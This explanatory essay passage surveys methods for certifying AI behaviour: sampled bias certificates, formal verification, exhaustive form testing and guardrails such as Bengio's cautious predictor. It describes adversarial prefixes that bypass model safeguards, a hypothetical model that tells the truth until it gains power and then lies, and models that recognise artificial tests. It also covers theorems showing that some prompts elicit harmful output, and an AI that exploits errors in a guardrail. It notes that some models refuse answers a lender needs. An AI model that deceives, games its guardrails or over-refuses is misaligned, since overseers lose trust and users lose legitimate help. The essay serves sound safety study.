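$S$ is a set of prompts drawn from the distribution $\Delta$, $L(S)$ is the LLM's answers to them, and $D$ is the detector's verdict, which is 0 for "unbiased". The result covers far more prompts than anyone could run because the auditor specifies a distribution rather than a list of questions.

Suppose the detector finds no bias in 50 random sets. LLMCert-B uses a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower bound $p$ solves $p^{50} = 0.025$, giving $p \approx 0.93$. The auditor can claim that at least about 93% of sets drawn in the same way get unbiased answers. One biased set among the 50 would lower the bound to 89%, and a bound of 99% would take 368 sets with no biased ones. A certificate based on 50 sets takes a minute or two to compute.

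Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models, all now old. Some prefixes were random strings of tokens, and others were adversarial, based on text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows results for 250 unfinished sentences about occupations, with gender as the attribute. The last two columns give the average lower and upper bounds.

| | Unbiased without a prefix | Random prefixes | Adversarial prefixes |
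|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

With 50 samples, the highest possible lower bound is 93%, so all five models did almost as well as they could with random prefixes. Mistral would have ranked first in an ordinary test without prefixes, but it did worst with the adversarial prefixes. Larger models were not consistently less biased than smaller ones. Some models, including Claude, scored well partly because they refused to answer, which counts as unbiased but would be useless to a lender.

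The certificate is only as reliable as the bias detector. For the sentences about occupations, the detector agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases. If every disagreement were a bias that the detector missed, people could find about a quarter of the answers biased even if the detector passed all of them. More samples would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

Each certificate also covers just one unfinished sentence, with prefixes drawn from one distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues describe this as average-case behaviour. If one prefix in a million produced an insult, 50 samples would almost certainly miss it, but a hostile user could search for that prefix.

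The method suits yes-or-no predictions better than conversation, because a program can compare two decisions without a bias detector. A bank could take 368 randomly chosen applications and change the stated race in each. If no decision changed, the bank could put the rate of such changes below 1%. Like other tests that change one word, this would not establish counterfactual fairness.

### Proofs about every input

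Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the statement to be proved as

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \ \psi(f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the neural network, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\psi$ is the required property. For a lender, $\mathcal{X}$ could be all applications with an income above 100,000 dollars and no missed payments, and $\psi$ could be that the model approves the loan. The verifier searches $\mathcal{X}$ for an input that violates $\psi$. If it proves that none exists, the guarantee covers every application in the set, including those the lender has never received.

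A fast way to look for such a proof is to give each input a range and calculate the range each layer of the network can produce, but this loses track of how the numbers are related. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds them. The sum is $2x_1$, so it also lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that treats the two results as independent instead calculates a range from −4 to 4, which is correct but twice as wide as necessary.

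The excess builds up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this shortcut inside parts of some small networks and compared the bounds with those from a tighter method. The bounds were off by 2 to 6 units in networks with four layers and by more than 700 in one with six. Bounds this loose can't control a score that should lie between 0 and 1.

A verifier can get a definite answer by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Where a unit could do either, the verifier checks both cases. Thirty such units give up to $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. Good software avoids checking most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

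*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit for verification at roughly 10 million parameters. Beyond that, verifiers run out of time or produce bounds too loose to use. LLMs have billions of parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights by dividing the work between two processors. But that network had a single hidden layer, while LLMs typically have dozens, and they ran the experiment to measure memory use.

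Text is also difficult to certify because there are so many possible inputs. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that there are about $10^{10{,}000}$ possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. To avoid this, the verifier needs a set of inputs with a mathematical structure it can use, such as strings that follow a fixed grammar.

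One could instead limit how much any change in the input may change the output, as individual fairness does. But the limits for each layer multiply, so the limit for the whole network becomes very loose. If each of 30 layers can double a difference, the network could be guaranteed only not to multiply it by more than about a billion. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* adds that these limits apply to distances between the numbers that represent words, not to differences between texts, and that enforcing them would stop a model from making the sharp distinctions some tasks need.

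Researchers have verified small pieces of language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) includes a proof at the scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The proof covers one skill, closing a quotation mark, on a declared set of prompts. The researchers verified a component they had constructed, not the mechanism GPT-2 had learned, and they found a counterexample outside the declared set.

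### Why software is easier to verify

A proof can cover every possible input even when the number of inputs is enormous. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's LLM, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, while the number of prompts has about 10,000.

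These proofs were possible because the property has an exact definition and the programs have a structure that a proof can follow. If a program checks a length before copying data, one argument about that check covers every possible input. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that a neural network also carries out a precise sequence of instructions, but that someone has to define correctness mathematically before proving anything about it. Nobody has an exact definition of "harmless advice", and a network's weights contain no length checks for a proof to use.

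A separate proof checker called Rocq checked the proofs, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. They still have to trust the description of the computer that the proofs rely on, which covers single-threaded programs on a particular kind of processor with a fixed amount of memory. The libraries may still have other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes specifying what to prove and modelling the system. They write for a company that works on formal verification, but the point is sound, because a program proven never to crash can still charge the wrong interest rate.

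A bank could do the same by asking an LLM to write a short scoring program and then verifying the program. A proof could show that the score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same, but not that the scores are accurate, because accuracy depends on whether borrowers repay.

### A form short enough to check completely

A predictor that reads a fixed form can sometimes be tested on every possible input, which removes the need for a proof. Suppose a form offers eight age bands, 20 job categories, ten levels of education, five ranges of working hours, five kinds of marital status, ten regions and two sexes. There are 800,000 ways to fill it in. At 100 predictions a second, an LLM could process all of them in a little over two hours. The bank could then compare the 400,000 pairs of forms that differ only in sex and find out whether that field ever changes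 the decision.

If the bank stores these answers and looks them up for real applicants, the comparison gives a worst-case guarantee with no sampling error. Storing the answers also protects the bank from randomness in the LLM and from later updates by the supplier. But the guarantee covers only how the system treats each form. Checking whether the predictions come true, and whether approval rates are equal among real applicants, still requires data about people.

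The approach stops working when the form gets longer. Ten more fields with ten options each would multiply the number of forms by ten billion, and even a short free-text box would make a complete check impossible in practice. A hospital therefore can't use this approach to check an LLM that reads discharge summaries.

### Can testing reveal what a model has learned?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that safety testing can never establish that an LLM has learned the goals its developers wanted. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule that has the model tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lie afterwards. Any observation made before that date fits both rules equally well. Arvan concludes that, because infinitely many such rules fit any set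 of tests, researchers can't know which one a model has learned until it misbehaves. He argues that examining a model's internal workings can't settle the question either, because that evidence also comes from a small sample of situations.

His argument assumes that the dangerous situations differ from any that researchers can test, and that the model can respond to the difference. Both assumptions are reasonable for an AI agent that might one day control a power grid. The date in his example has passed without incident, but this doesn't refute his argument, because he could choose a later one.

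However, the argument proves less than Arvan claims. It is the problem of induction, which applies equally to a logistic regression, a new drug or a human employee. Arvan accepts the comparison with people and suggests relying on the remedies we use for them, such as incentives, deterrence and policing. He also calls the number of possible prompts uncountable, but a fixed vocabulary and a length limit make it finite. A proof about a network's weights can cover situations that nobody has tested, though such proofs are so far mostly infeasible for LLMs.

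The argument doesn't affect the bank with 800,000 possible forms, because the bank has tested them all. An LLM with fixed weights and settings also can't change its behaviour on a particular date unless that date appears in its input. The hospital's discharge summaries, however, contain dates, new drug names and other signs of when they were written, so a model could behave differently on next year's summaries. Arvan is right that no test on past patients can rule this out. The hospital can at least test the model on real summaries in their usual format, since earlier bias audits found that models can often recognise an artificial test.

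### What the limits on alignment assume

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about alignment, meaning training or instructions that make a model helpful and harmless. They treat the model's text as a mixture of two sources:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

$P_{-}$ tends to produce bad text, $P_{+}$ produces better text, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_{-}$ before anyone enters a prompt. By the theorem, if $\alpha$ is above zero, however small, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as $P_{-}$ alone.

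The reasoning is Bayesian. A prompt is evidence about which source the text comes from, and the model continues it accordingly. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely under the bad source. The odds of the bad source double with each sentence, so they are about even after 20 sentences and about 1,000 to 1 after 30. Better training helps little in this calculation, because making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller adds only about ten sentences to the prompt required to reach the same odds.

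Any model can be described as a mixture, so the important assumption is that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text gets. If they became alike after a few sentences, further text would provide no more evidence about which source produced it. The theorem also requires that users can write anything, at sufficient length, and that the model's weights don't change. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that a protective instruction at the start of the prompt only increases the length of text needed to elicit bad behavior. Having the model write several answers and picking the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee safety either. Wolf and colleagues also tested parts of the theory on Llama models.

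A fixed form doesn't meet the theorem's condition that prompts can be chosen freely. If a form has ten fields and no entry can more than double the odds, the odds can rise only from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The set of possible answers is also fixed, so the worst a bad source can do is give a wrong score. The theorem is more relevant to a lender that lets applicants add a personal statement, because an applicant has a reason to write whatever raises the score. Even then, a bad prompt can exist while the average error rate is low. A statistical bound still holds for ordinary applicants, but not for people who have learned how to exploit the model.

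Filters are another common safeguard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones for some models, and that filtering the answers is also intractable in some settings. These results apply to filters that are separate from the model, without access to its internals. The paper concludes that developers can't leave all the judgement to a filter, and that the model itself needs some.

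For a narrow predictor, a simple program can reject any form with an invalid entry and any output other than "yes", "no" or a number from 0 to 1. No cryptographic assumption prevents this kind of filtering. The program can't check whether a predicted risk of 14% is correct, but no filter could do that before the outcome, and the error rate can be measured later.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, consider how many mistakes a model can make compared with its safest possible response. The best achievable limit on mistakes equals a quantity called Littlestone's dimension. Other researchers have proved that no fast algorithm can approximate this quantity in general if certain logic problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable when people don't have full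 access to the safe responses. They see an advantage in this, because attackers have the same difficulty predicting what will break the model's safeguards.

That hardness applies to large collections of possible responses. The dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of responses, so with two permitted answers it is at most 1. One can also estimate the average error rate from a sample without calculating the best worst-case limit.

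Spelda and Stritecky also mention a result by Glukhov and colleagues that censoring an LLM's outputs is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always give the right verdict. The result relies on a theorem about all possible computer programs, and Spelda and Stritecky consider it hard to apply to real models. It does not cover a predictor with finitely many inputs and outputs, since a computer could in principle check every case.

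*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) examines how much any alignment method could achieve with a given starting model and reward, assuming that the reward perfectly reflects what people want. Developers can use this limit to see whether a better training method would help, but it doesn't rule out harmful responses.

### Safety relative to a model of the world

Some researchers think worst-case arguments are a reason to build AI differently. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show only that the probability of harm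 is below some limit.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to recommend which patients can go home early. The world model would give each patient's chance of dying after early discharge and after a longer stay. The specification might require that early discharge raise no patient's risk of dying by more than 0.1 percentage points. The verifier would check each recommendation against the world model before a doctor received it. The LLM itself could remain opaque, because the proof would be about its recommendation, not its weights.

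This avoids the problem of verifying billions of weights, but the guarantee now depends on the world model. If that model underestimates the risk for patients who live alone, the system will approve dangerous discharges even though the proof is correct. Building the world model also requires knowing what would have happened to the same patient under a different decision, which is the same kind of causal knowledge that counterfactual fairness requires. A team could at least write down and test a rough model for a loan or a hospital discharge, but it is much harder to imagine a reliable model of everything a general-purpose chatbot's advice might lead people to do.

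Specifications are hard to write for similar reasons. The rule "no patient dies" would forbid almost every discharge, and a limit on deaths alone would leave out pain, infections caught in hospital and the needs of patients waiting for a bed. The hospital would have to settle these questions before anyone could begin a proof.

By late 2026, progress has been clearest on the verifier. Claude's proofs about software show that an AI can write long proofs that a separate program checks, as the proposal requires. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, has supported work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. But the software proofs used an existing description of a processor. No comparably exact description of patients exists, so the bottleneck that Tolmach and Klaus see in software is likely to be far worse in a hospital.

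### Bengio's cautious predictor

To deal with an uncertain world model, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a system that considers many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as data arrive. The system blocks an action if a theory that is still plausible predicts too much harm. Bengio and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024).

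Suppose a hospital has three theories about a new treatment.

| | Starting probability | Probability after the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 60% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Theory B | 30% | 9.9% | 4% |
| Theory C | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |

Averaging the predictions, weighted by the current probabilities, gives a risk of about 0.5%. A hospital with a 1% limit would allow the treatment. But the data haven't ruled out Theory B, and if it is true, the real risk is 4%.

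A cautious bound takes the highest risk predicted by any theory that remains plausible:

$$h(x) = \max_{\tau:\ P(\tau \mid D)\ \ge\ \delta P(\tau)} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a theory, $D$ is the data and $x$ is the proposed action. With $\delta$ at 5%, a theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a twentieth of its starting value. Theory B stays because its probability of 9.9% is above its cutoff of 1.5%, while theory C drops out because its 0.1% is below its cutoff of 0.5%. The bound is therefore 4%, and the guardrail blocks the treatment.

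The guarantee comes from the same betting argument used to certify thresholds for abstention. If a theory is true, a gambler betting against it has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. The true theory's probability also has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its starting value. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory never leaves the list and the bound is never lower than the real risk. The guarantee is stronger than that of conformal methods in one respect, because the data don't have to be independent or exchangeable.

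In return, the true theory must be on the list from the start. If all three theories omit a dangerous interaction with another drug, the bound can be far too low. The hospital can at least examine how it collected its cases to judge exchangeability, but nobody can confirm that a list of theories contains the true one. A longer list is more likely to contain it but also makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose a fourth theory predicts a 90% chance of harm for patients with a rare gene, and the data include no such patients. The data barely change that theory's probability, so it stays on the list and the guardrail blocks the treatment for anyone with the gene, or for everyone if the hospital doesn't test for it.

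Computation is another obstacle. The update is simple arithmetic for three theories, but a system meant to supervise an advanced AI would have to consider an astronomical number of them. Bengio plans to train neural networks to approximate the probabilities. The bound then depends on how accurate the approximation is, and an AI that searches for permitted actions may find those where the guardrail underestimates harm, much as training can exploit the errors of a cost model. The 2024 paper leaves turning the theorem into a practical guardrail as an open problem.

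In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a larger design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could answer questions directly or check another AI's actions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June of that year to develop the design.

A hospital could already try the cautious bound on a small scale. It could take a dozen existing risk models for 90-day mortality, update the probability that each is correct as outcomes arrive, and send a patient to a doctor whenever any model that is still plausible gives a high risk. None of the models would be exactly true, so the theorem would not strictly apply, and the hospital would still have to count how often patients with a low bound died.
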